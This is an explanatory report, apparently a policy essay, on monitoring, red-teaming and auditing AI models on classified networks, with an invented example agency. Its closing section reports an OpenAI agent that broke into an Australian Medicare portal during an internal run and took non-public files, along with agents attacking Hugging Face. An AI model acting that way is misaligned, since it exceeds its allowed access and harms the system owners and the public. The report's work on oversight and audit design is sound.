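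The red team gets different amounts of information in different tests, from white-box access, which normally means seeing a system's internals, to "hidden-box" access. The example agency could do the same by having a former reviewer who knows how the monitoring works design some of the seeded cases. The catch rate for those cases would better indicate how well the monitoring would detect misuse by a dishonest administrator.

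SABER's testers are also supposed to test more than the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian points out that an enemy could manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links instead. The equivalents at the agency are the archive, the search tool and the logging software. But SABER's score measures how much damage an attack does, not whether the defenders noticed it, although DARPA also planned to experiment with stealth. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that DARPA announced a $3.9 million SABER contract with BAE Systems in February 2026. DARPA does not appear to have published any findings from SABER.

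### Exercises in 2026

In 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. There seems to be no public account of a red-team exercise that tested the monitoring of a language model on those networks. One may have taken place, but its results would probably be classified.

The closest public activity to such testing is preparation. Citing Politico, The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that Cyber Command and the National Security Agency have formed a task force to assess how to deploy commercial models safely on their most highly classified systems. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a half-day discussion exercise that the Army held with industry leaders at the Pentagon on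 April 27. The exercise was about using AI to defend networks, so it did not test anyone's monitoring of an AI system.

Ordinary network defence exercises score teams on detection. In Britain's Defence Cyber Marvel, held in February 2026, up to 40 teams defended simulated networks against attackers for five days. Garside, in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, writes that the judges scored teams on detecting attacks, reporting incidents, keeping systems available and restoring them. (His company, Elastic, supplied defensive software for the exercise.) The example agency could score its own exercises on the same four criteria, so that a team that catches every seeded case by switching the assistant off for a week would lose points for availability.

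## Audits by cleared third parties

The example agency plants its own test cases and scores its own reviewers, so its director could hide a bad result. (The agency and its figures are invented.) An audit gives the same evidence to outsiders, who report to somebody the director does not control. Auditors for a classified network are hard to find, because most people who know how to evaluate a language model lack the clearance to enter the building.

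### Who is allowed in

In the United States, five kinds of organisation could plausibly do the work.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Expertise in AI | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Legal right to the agency's staff and records, with a national security exception at the Pentagon | Can start its own inquiries, but the president can remove its head | Strong on records and procedures, usually thin on models | Head of the agency and Congress |
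| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | Legal right to records, weaker for intelligence | Outside the executive branch | Some in-house specialists | Congress |
| Federally funded research centre, such as those run by RAND and MITRE | Whatever the sponsoring agency grants, often including sensitive data | May not compete with industry, but depends on its sponsor's money | Often strong, with many cleared staff | Sponsoring agency |
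| Government AI institute, such as NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement | Separate from vendors, but part of the same government as the customer | Strongest on testing models | Its own department |
| Cleared private firm | By contract | Paid by whoever hires it | Varies | Whoever hires it |

The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoW OIG in recent documents, DoD OIG in older ones) has legal access to the people and materials it considers necessary, under a law cited in its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The secretary can still block an audit that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans if he judges this necessary for national security, but Congress must then receive notice. GAO can sue most agencies that withhold records, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

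A right to records is of little use if the records are incomplete. When the Pentagon's inspector general examined Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal, the office could not obtain the whole chat and had to rely partly on a transcript published by The Atlantic (DoD OIG, 2025). That transcript was available because a journalist happened to be in the chat. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement instead. The office still established that some of his messages matched information classified as secret.

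An oversight office's independence can also fail if its head is dismissed, or if it keeps its powers but loses the staff who use them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, and ended its contractor support within seven days. Staffing has since partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

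No group in the table has both a legal right of entry and deep knowledge of language models, so a mixed team makes sense. At the example agency, three auditors from the inspector general's office lead the work and borrow two engineers from a research centre that another agency sponsors.

### Clearing the auditors

A personal clearance starts with a long form about the applicant's homes, jobs, debts and foreign contacts. Investigators then check the answers. In recent years, a first Top Secret clearance has often taken more than six months. Some intelligence programmes require further approval, sometimes with a polygraph test. Non-citizens normally cannot get a clearance, which rules out many AI researchers.

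A firm also needs a facility clearance, which it cannot apply for on its own. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a specific need. The government then examines whether foreigners own or influence the firm, and vets its senior managers. If the firm wants to keep classified notes in its own offices, it also needs approved storage. The sponsorship rule creates a conflict of interest when the sponsor is the agency under audit, because that agency then decides whether the auditor can work. The inspector general would be a better sponsor.

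Anthropic's clearances took 18 months. The example agency keeps its logs for 180 days, so it would delete three full sets while an auditor waited that long. The agency therefore clears a standing team of auditors before the assistant goes into service.

An auditing organization can also have uncleared specialists write test questions and analysis programs outside the customer's environment, then have cleared colleagues run them inside. This widens the pool of experts, but the person who designed a test never sees the strange answers it produces, which are often the most informative.

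### From scope to findings

The auditors first choose questions they can answer. At the example agency, they ask whether the agency detected and acted on misuse between January and June, and whether the figures it released for those months were true. Federal audits follow GAO's Government Auditing Standards (the Yellow Book), and evaluations follow a separate Blue Book, according to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). These standards govern how auditors work, so the auditors also need criteria for judging the agency. GAO has a framework of key practices for AI, from design to continuous monitoring, but the numerical limits have to come from the agency's own agreement with its vendor.

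On the day they announce the audit, the auditors order the agency to stop deleting logs, because audits are slow. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General announced an evaluation of Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, on September 9, 2024 (*Project Announcement*, 2024), and finished it 17 months later. Without the order, the example agency would delete every exchange from before the announcement within the first six months of an audit. The order leaves the auditors about 6.4 million exchanges to work with.

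They then get read-only access to the logs, the classifiers' scores, the referrals and the ledger of released figures. They also calculate the hash of the weights on the live servers and compare it with the version the agency accepted. Finally, they list everyone with administrator rights and ask for the approval for each account. A recent audit of Advana, a data platform that the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) runs, suggests that this last check matters. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* reports that 26 of 29 privileged users had received their access without accurate and complete request forms. The office also had no effective process for monitoring what users did.

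The auditors then draw a random sample of records to read. They generate the random numbers that pick the records only after the agency has given them the latest hash of the log, which fixes its contents. If they picked the records first, someone could edit the chosen exchanges before the agency handed over the hash.

The auditors draw two samples, because a single one would miss most of what they want to know:

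- They read 600 of the alarms that reviewers dismissed, which takes 20 hours at two minutes each. Reviewers normally dismiss about 479 alarms a week, of which about two are real, so the sample should contain two or three real cases. If reviewers had been dismissing ten real cases a week, it would contain about 12.
- They read 1,200 exchanges drawn from all traffic, which takes 40 hours. This sample shows what ordinary use looks like, and whether the log records it properly. But even if none of the 1,200 is misuse, the true share could be as high as 0.25%, or 625 prompts a week, which is 25 times the amount the agency believes it has.

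To check accuracy, the auditors rerun the agency's 350 monthly questions themselves and add 150 new ones that nobody at the agency has seen. Suppose the assistant scores 91% on the monthly questions and 80% on the new ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The agency may have tuned the assistant's standing instructions to the monthly questions, or the auditors may have written harder ones. To help determine which, the auditors can run the model and instructions used at acceptance on both sets. If that version also scores 80% on the new questions, they are probably harder. The auditors can also add their own seeded cases and keep the list from the agency's test team.

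### Looking for what the log leaves out

All of this assumes that the log is complete, and sampling the log cannot test that assumption. Accountants have the same problem with inventories, where picking items from the books and looking for them in the warehouse reveals only missing goods. To find missing entries, they pick goods in the warehouse and look for them in the books, which they call a floor-to-book test. The accounting firm that examined NGA's finances for 2025 recommended adding such tests to the agency's annual inventory, according to NGA OIG.

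Auditors can check an AI assistant's log against the evidence that its use leaves elsewhere. They pick 60 finished reports that analysts wrote with the assistant's help and look for the matching exchanges in the log. If 3% of such reports came from an office that the log omits, a sample of 60 would have about an 84% chance of revealing the gap. An office might withhold its reports from the sample, so the auditors also compare the processing time recorded by the servers with the time that the logged exchanges should have taken. If the logged exchanges account for only 88% of the recorded time, the auditors ask what used the rest. They also search other machines for copies of the model's weights.

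An AI auditor needs the option of reaching no conclusion when the records are too poor to support one. NGA's accountants did this when they issued a disclaimer of opinion, declining to say whether the agency's financial statements were accurate. Without that option, an agency could get a better audit result by keeping bad logs than by keeping good ones that show a few failures.

Auditors cannot force an agency to act on their findings. CDAO rejected 10 of the 12 recommendations in the Advana audit. Officials said it had not put all the controls in place, partly because they did not believe the federal requirements applied to every system. Even when an agency agrees to a recommendation, it may not act quickly. In June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened a follow-up on unfinished recommendations from five earlier reports. The oldest report, from August 2023, is a classified evaluation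 of how defence intelligence agencies use software that processes human language.

### What a public summary tells the reader

The Maven evaluation shows how little of an audit may become public. Maven's software detects and tracks objects in images and video from aircraft and satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs the part that handles this imagery. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the inspectors general started the review on their own initiative. They issued their report on February 10, 2026. The report is classified, and DoD OIG (2026) notes that no redacted version is available. The public record, DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, shows one open recommendation, with the words "Report is Classified" in place of its text.

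The Pentagon's page indicates only that something needed fixing, but NGA's inspector general, a partner in the evaluation, described the problem in broad terms. It reported to Congress that NGA had made "significant progress" in bringing Maven into the agency's work but had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's current and future AI capabilities. It recommended that the agency create one, with milestones and a plan for upkeep.

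Neither would learn how often Maven misidentifies an object, or whether anyone tracks that. Even the classified report may not contain an error rate, because the evaluation was meant to assess how well NGA had integrated and fielded the software. For the same reason, the absence of any mention of misuse is not evidence that none occurred. DoW OIG's *Project Announcement* (2026) discloses even less about its evaluation of a classified programme, because the evaluation's objective is also classified.

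Suppose the example agency's auditors publish a short summary. A careful reader could get this much from it:

| Sentence in the summary | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We read 1,200 exchanges and found no unreported misuse." | If the sample was random, such misuse is probably below 0.25% of traffic | Whether there were none or 600 a week |
| "Reviewers handled alarms in line with policy." | The agency has a policy, and the auditors compared the reviewers' work with it | Whether the policy is any good |
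| "We made six recommendations, four of them classified." | At least six things needed to change | How serious they were |
| "The agency agreed with all six." | The agency says it will act | Whether it has |

The summary would be more useful if it also stated how the auditors drew the sample, which records they requested but did not get, and how many findings they left out. The number of omissions matters because the audited agency often helps decide what the public may read. In 2022, for example, GAO published a version of a sensitive report on the Pentagon's AI without the information that the Pentagon had deemed sensitive.

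### The GAO study of October 2026

Auditors can review a project's monitoring only if the project has some. The best public evidence on whether projects do is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, which examines how the Pentagon applies its own guidance on responsible AI. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of effort. CDAO writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies are supposed to carry it out.

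Between June and August 2025, GAO asked officials at ten of these organisations about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.

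Three of the ten answers were "don't know", which is weaker evidence of a problem than "no". Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that some of the projects were at an early stage. GAO also warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 by February 2026. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, the true share of officials who did not know could have been anywhere from 11% to 60%. The seven reassuring answers call for as much caution, because they record what officials expected, and a survey cannot show whether the monitoring would catch anything.

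The figures on staffing and progress are firmer. Military Times reports that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The council where the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials at four organisations had difficulties during that period which more collaboration could have eased. The count of incomplete lines of effort is a poor guide to how much any one of them matters, but progress has been slow for a four-year-old plan.

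The rules are another obstacle for an auditor. Czyz noted that the tenets come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction. An auditor who found a system running without monitoring might therefore have no binding rule to cite. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible AI," which, according to GAO, now includes using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

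GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by October 22, only eight days after publication. GAO also suggested that Congress order the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. Those recommendations arose from problems that directly affect classified systems, such as GAO's finding that the Pentagon's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones. If the count of 378 also leaves them out, an outside auditor has no public list of the systems that most need attention.

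### Audits that disclose less

An auditor can run some checks without seeing the agency's data. One method uses a machine with a sealed area of memory. The auditor encrypts a set of test questions, and the agency loads the model. An agreed program decrypts the questions inside the sealed area, runs the test and outputs a score. The machine's attestation confirms which program ran and covers the hashes of the program, the model and the questions. The agency never sees the questions, so it cannot tune the assistant to them, and the auditor never sees the weights or the answers.

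Schnabl and colleagues proposed this arrangement in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and built a prototype that ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, one of Meta's open models. They aimed to let a vendor and an auditor who do not trust each other produce a result that third parties can verify. On an air-gapped network, staff would also have to carry in the chip manufacturer's certificates, and the score would still need review before release. Much of the cost is labour, because someone both sides trust has to inspect the program and reinspect it whenever it changes.

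Even with an attested score, the agency could submit a sound model for the test and run a different one for its staff, unless the live servers also attest to the same hash. An uncleared auditor would have to base the questions on public documents, so the score would be weak evidence of how the assistant handles the agency's archive. The score also does not show whether reviewers read their alarms.

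A zero-knowledge proof does without the sealed chip. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the agency first publishes a commitment c = C(W, r), where W stands for the weights and r is a random number that keeps them hidden. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the agency cannot later swap the weights inside. For a question x and an answer y, the agency then proves this statement:

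"I know a W and an r such that C(W, r) = c and f(W, x) = y."

Here f is the model's calculation. The auditor can check the proof quickly and learns nothing about W. A longer version can also hide the answers and prove only that at least 315 of 350 matched the key.

Producing a proof takes a lot of computing time, because the prover has to account for every step of the calculation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, the example agency's 350 monthly questions would take about 88 hours. Proving a week's traffic would take one machine seven years. Newer methods may be faster, but many current models are much larger.

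Proofs about simple arithmetic take far less computation. The agency could commit to its log and prove that a released misuse count equals the number of confirmed cases in it, so an auditor wouldn't need to recount them. Unlike an attestation, the proof would remain reliable even if the agency could take the chip apart. But it would still be valid if a reviewer had wrongly closed a case or an office had never been connected to the log.

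## Turning an alarm inside into a fix

An audit can confirm that an alarm was real, but analysts keep getting wrong answers until somebody repairs the assistant. A participant in a workshop that Rao and colleagues describe found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". On an air-gapped network, the plan has to cover both the agency and the vendor, because the agency can see the fault but often only the vendor can correct it.

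Consider one fault at the example agency (the fault and all its figures are invented). The archive takes in a large collection of company accounts. In their multi-page tables, which have column headings only on the first page, the assistant often adds up the wrong column, as it did with the payments to the shipping firm. About one answer in ten uses such a table, and the fault spoils a fifth of those. Two more answers in every hundred are therefore wrong, which raises the error rate from 4% to 6%. If nobody contains the fault, it runs for 77 days:

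| Stage | Who acts | Days | What crosses the boundary | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Agency's graders | 35 | Nothing | 25,000 |
| Confirm | Agency's test team | 5 | At most a one-line notice | 3,600 |
| Release a description | Test team and release reviewer | 5 | Invented examples and version numbers go out | 3,600 |
| Reproduce | Vendor, with answers from the agency | 10 | Questions go in, reviewed answers come out | 7,100 |
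| Correct | Vendor | 12 | Nothing | 8,600 |
| Import | Vendor signs, agency checks | 7 | The signed update goes in | 5,000 |
| Retest | Agency's test team | 3 | Pass or fail goes out | 2,100 |
| Total | | 77 | | 55,000 |

### From the alarm to containment

The cumulative-sum chart raises the alarm on day 35, the average wait for a rise of this size. By then the graders have read 1,000 answers and marked about 60 as wrong, compared with the 40 they would normally expect. The test team sorts the 60 by office, server, task and document collection. About 24 come from the 100 answers that used multi-page tables, and 36 come from the other 900.

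That pattern is too strong to be chance, but a weaker one could be. If the team compares the errors in 20 ways, at least one comparison will probably look significant by chance. The team therefore grades 100 new answers that use such tables, which takes ten hours. It also types the missing headings into copies of a few documents and asks the same questions again. If the answers are now correct, the team knows that the missing headings caused the errors.

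The agency contains the fault on day 40. The assistant still finds multi-page tables and shows the pages, but no longer calculates from them. This affects 25,000 answers a week. The fault would have made 5,000 of them wrong, so staff also lose about 20,000 answers that it would not have affected. The offices that lose the most will ask for exceptions. Agreeing beforehand on the error rate that triggers containment helps, and workshop participants asked for such "deviation thresholds".

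Containment also interferes with the monitoring, because once the assistant stops calculating from these tables, the error rate in the weekly sample falls back to about 4% whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. So the agency needs a test account without the restriction, where it can keep asking questions about tables.

The agency must also address the roughly 28,600 wrong answers that staff have already received, some of which are now in finished reports. It can use its logs to identify the 143,000 answers that used such tables. After the repair, it can rerun the prompts behind them, equal to four days of normal traffic, and warn the analysts whose totals have changed.

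### What each side can repair

| Repair | Who can make it | When it helps | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the previous version | Agency | The fault came with an update | Removes the update's other improvements, including security fixes |
| Change the standing instructions | Agency | The model can do the task if told how | May change unrelated answers |
| Change the retrieval | Agency | The search supplies wrong or unreadable passages | Staff may lose documents they need |
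| Tighten a filter | Agency | The classifier already gives this misuse a fairly high score | More false alarms |
| Suspend a function | Agency | The harm is serious or the cause unknown | Staff lose the function |
| Correct the supporting software | Usually vendor | The model receives damaged text | Needs import and a retest |
| Build a new classifier | Vendor | Misuse takes a form the old classifier misses | Needs new test cases and thresholds |
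| Retrain the model | Vendor | The model lacks the skill | Any behaviour may change, so the full acceptance test is necessary |

The agency can make the first five repairs in hours or days. Rolling back the software would not help with the tables, because only the archive changed. A new standing instruction, "find the column headings before you add anything up", might help a little. If tests showed that it prevented half the errors, the agency could use it instead of suspending the calculations, although staff would still get 2,500 extra wrong answers a week.

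Tightening a filter gives reviewers more work. If the agency lowered its misuse threshold so that 1,000 alarms a week reached reviewers instead of 500, they would need another 17 hours a week. They might still miss forbidden requests split over several days. If reading longer histories does not help, the vendor has to build a classifier for sequences of requests.

Retraining is the slowest repair and the hardest to check. A new model also contains whatever restrictions the vendor has trained into it, which the D.C. Circuit treated as a supply chain risk. Since the agency holds the weights, it could fine-tune them itself, adjusting them slightly through further training on its own examples. But the vendor would then not have the model the agency uses and could not reproduce its faults. The agency would also have to repeat the fine-tuning on every new version.

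### Getting the fault out of the building

The vendor cannot receive the failed exchanges, so the test team writes 20 invented tables with the same layout, on topics such as school lunches and bus timetables. The assistant fails on each of them about as often as it does on the real tables. The team sends ten to the vendor and keeps ten back. It also sends the exact versions of the model and software, the settings, and the number of times the assistant failed on each table.

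A common problem at this stage is that the vendor runs the example and gets the right answer. It may be running a newer version than the agency, so it needs to keep a working copy of every version that a customer still uses. It may also just have been lucky. If a table makes the assistant fail in a fraction q of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

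If a fault appears in one run in five (q = 0.2), the vendor needs 14 runs (n = 14). Ten runs would miss the fault about 11% of the time. If it appears in one run in a hundred, the vendor needs 299 runs.

If a vendor's follow-up question takes two days to get in and the answer takes five to get out, each round lasts a week, and the assistant gives 5,000 wrong answers in that time if nobody has contained the fault. The agency should therefore include details the vendor is likely to ask about, such as whether the assistant still fails when the table fits on one page.

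### Getting the correction in

The vendor changes the document reader, the program that turns scanned pages into text, so that it repeats the headings on every page. The vendor tests the new version on its own invented documents, signs it and sends it to the agency on a disc. The agency checks the signature and scans the files, as it did with the evaluation harness.

These checks have gaps. Someone could present an old version with a known weakness as the latest update, because its signature is still valid. The agency should check that each version number is higher than the last and require separate approval for a deliberate rollback. A malware scanner can inspect the document reader's code, but scanning a new model's weights does not show how the model will behave, and only testing can give evidence of that.

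*How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to apply updates within timeframes based on risk, or automatically where the operational impact is low. An air-gapped agency cannot fetch updates automatically, but it can decide in advance how urgent each type of update is. It could give a new list of blocked phrases a one-day review and a new model the full seven days.

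In the retest, the team first runs the 350 monthly questions on the frozen archive and compares the answers with the reference run to see whether the repair has broken anything else. This comparison would usually miss a fall of two points. The team wrote those questions before the company accounts arrived, so it also asks 100 new questions about multi-page tables and runs the ten examples it kept back. Before the repair, about 24 of the 100 answers would have been wrong. If the number falls to about four, the repair has worked. If it falls only to 12, the vendor has probably fixed the layouts it saw and missed others. A second attempt, from a new description to another retest, would take 37 more days.

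The agency then restores the calculations in stages, to 5% of traffic in the first week, 25% in the second and all of it in the third. In the first week, graders read 200 answers that use multi-page tables and expect about eight errors, compared with 48 before the repair. The total of 55,000 assumes that everyone gets the corrected version on day 77. Without containment, a staged return would add about 8,500 wrong answers, so slow stages make sense only while the rest of the staff are protected from the fault.

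Afterwards, the agency adds some of the table questions to its monthly test, and the vendor adds the invented tables to the tests it runs before each release. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who call for this kind of feedback between pre-deployment and post-deployment tests. The vendor can also warn other customers whose archives may contain such tables. The agency saves the corrected system's answers as a new reference run but keeps the original, because if it compared each version only with the previous one, accuracy could fall a point at a time without triggering an alarm.

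### Faults that appear only inside

Some faults cannot be reproduced with harmless substitute data. The model may confuse a weapon's classified name with an ordinary word, or the search may return poor results only when it covers millions of similar documents. Other faults depend on the hardware or the load, like the one at Anthropic where the same prompt worked once and failed the next time.

The agency's staff can narrow down some of these faults themselves. If a fault arrived with a bundle of eight changes and one of them caused it, the staff can find that change in three tests. They undo four changes and test again, then halve the suspect group twice more, testing each time. This doesn't work if two changes cause the fault only in combination. The vendor can also send in a diagnostic program that compares each step of the calculation with the expected result. The agency runs it and releases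 only the number of the first step that differs, after checking that the program cannot output anything else.

If neither method works, someone from the vendor has to look at the real exchange. The two cleared engineers in the example agreement can do this on site. Within an hour, they may recognise a cause that the agency's staff would not have thought to describe. But the engineers cannot discuss the exchange with the person who wrote the document reader if that person lacks clearance. Vendor staff may also be too quick to blame the customer's documents.

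For most faults, it is better to have the engineers find the cause and write the invented example themselves, while the correction is made in the vendor's main product. If that cut reproduction from ten days to two, it would save eight days. Letting the engineers write the correction inside would save 22 days by skipping the release, reproduction and import stages, but the agency would then have a private version that the vendor cannot maintain, and the next official update would overwrite the repair. A private repair is worthwhile only when the agency can neither wait nor do without the function.

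### Which days are worth saving

Let r be the number of extra wrong answers a day, about 714 here. Let D₁ be the days before containment, D₂ the days from containment to the end of the retest, and e the share of the extra errors that containment prevents. Then

extra wrong answers = r × [D₁ + (1 − e) × D₂]

Without containment, e is zero and the total is 55,000 wrong answers. If the agency contains the fault completely on day 40, the total is about 28,600, so containment prevents 26,400 wrong answers, nearly half. If containment stops only 80% of the errors from day 40 on, it still prevents about 21,100.

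Once a fault is completely contained, shortening the later stages prevents no more wrong answers and only gives staff their calculations back sooner, so detection is the main stage worth shortening. If graders read 400 answers a week instead of 200, a cumulative-sum chart with a similar rate of false alarms would detect this fault in about three weeks. This would take 20 more hours of grading a week and prevent 10,000 wrong answers. If such a fault occurs once a year, that is about six minutes of extra grading for each wrong answer prevented. Cutting the import from seven days to two would prevent 3,600 wrong answers, and only without containment.

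The balance is different for a large fault. If the error rate jumped from 4% to 15% and the chart raised the alarm after a week, staff would receive 27,500 extra wrong answers before the alarm and 165,000 in the 42 days after it. Containing the fault after five days spent confirming it would prevent about three quarters of the total. So the agency might act before confirming the fault, for example by undoing the latest update. The chart seldom raises a false alarm, so acting early would rarely disrupt work unnecessarily.

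The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* similarly advises boards to accept brief outages, more frequent patching and an occasional bad patch on internet-facing services. The advice on outages also suits the example agency. A bad patch is a bigger problem behind an air gap, where a replacement takes a week to arrive, so the agency should always keep the previous version installed.

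### The Medicare portal

In a 2026 case, much of the delay had nothing to do with an air gap. On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal run, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using documents the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. It said the agent had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

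The roles here differ from those at the example agency. OpenAI had the logs of what its agent did, while Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had the system that needed fixing. The dates below are in Australian time, so the breach is dated June 19.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | August 12 or earlier to September 10 | At least 29 |
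| Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | September 10 to 15 | 5 |

Detection took the largest share of the 88 days, as it does in the example. OpenAI found the breach only when it searched old runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Such searches are expensive. In October the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

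The 29 days before the notification are harder to excuse. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. But the email they eventually sent was short and contained no patient data. It explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, and listed what the model had read. Even a warning without those details would have let Services Australia start investigating in August.

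OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff began to validate the report on Monday, September 14, confirmed the weakness the next day and took the portal offline that evening. They could have closed it when they first read the email on Friday, with little disruption, because the portal mainly served researchers. But if an agency shut down a service after every unverified tip, anyone with an email account could take it offline. A known contact at OpenAI would have made the warning easier to trust.

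The harm also built up differently, because the example assistant produces wrong answers every day, whereas OpenAI reported no continuing access by its agent. But anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it until the portal went offline. The government then chose to replace the old system rather than rely on a patch, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform.

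At the hearing on October 6, Kwon apologised and said it was better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon also said the company now monitors models in real time during training tests, and that this had let it alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of one case, but it suggests that most of the 83-day delay between the June breach and the email was avoidable.

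Australia has no deadline for such reports yet. In November its government accepted 18 review recommendations, which ask officials to consider time limits for reporting but set no rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

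Under their own agreement, the example agency and its vendor must tell each other about any serious fault within two days of discovering it, even if the cause is still unknown. The notice goes to a named duty officer, who must acknowledge it. The agency's officials approve the notice's wording ("serious fault, details to follow") in advance, so that it can leave the building without waiting five days for a full release review.
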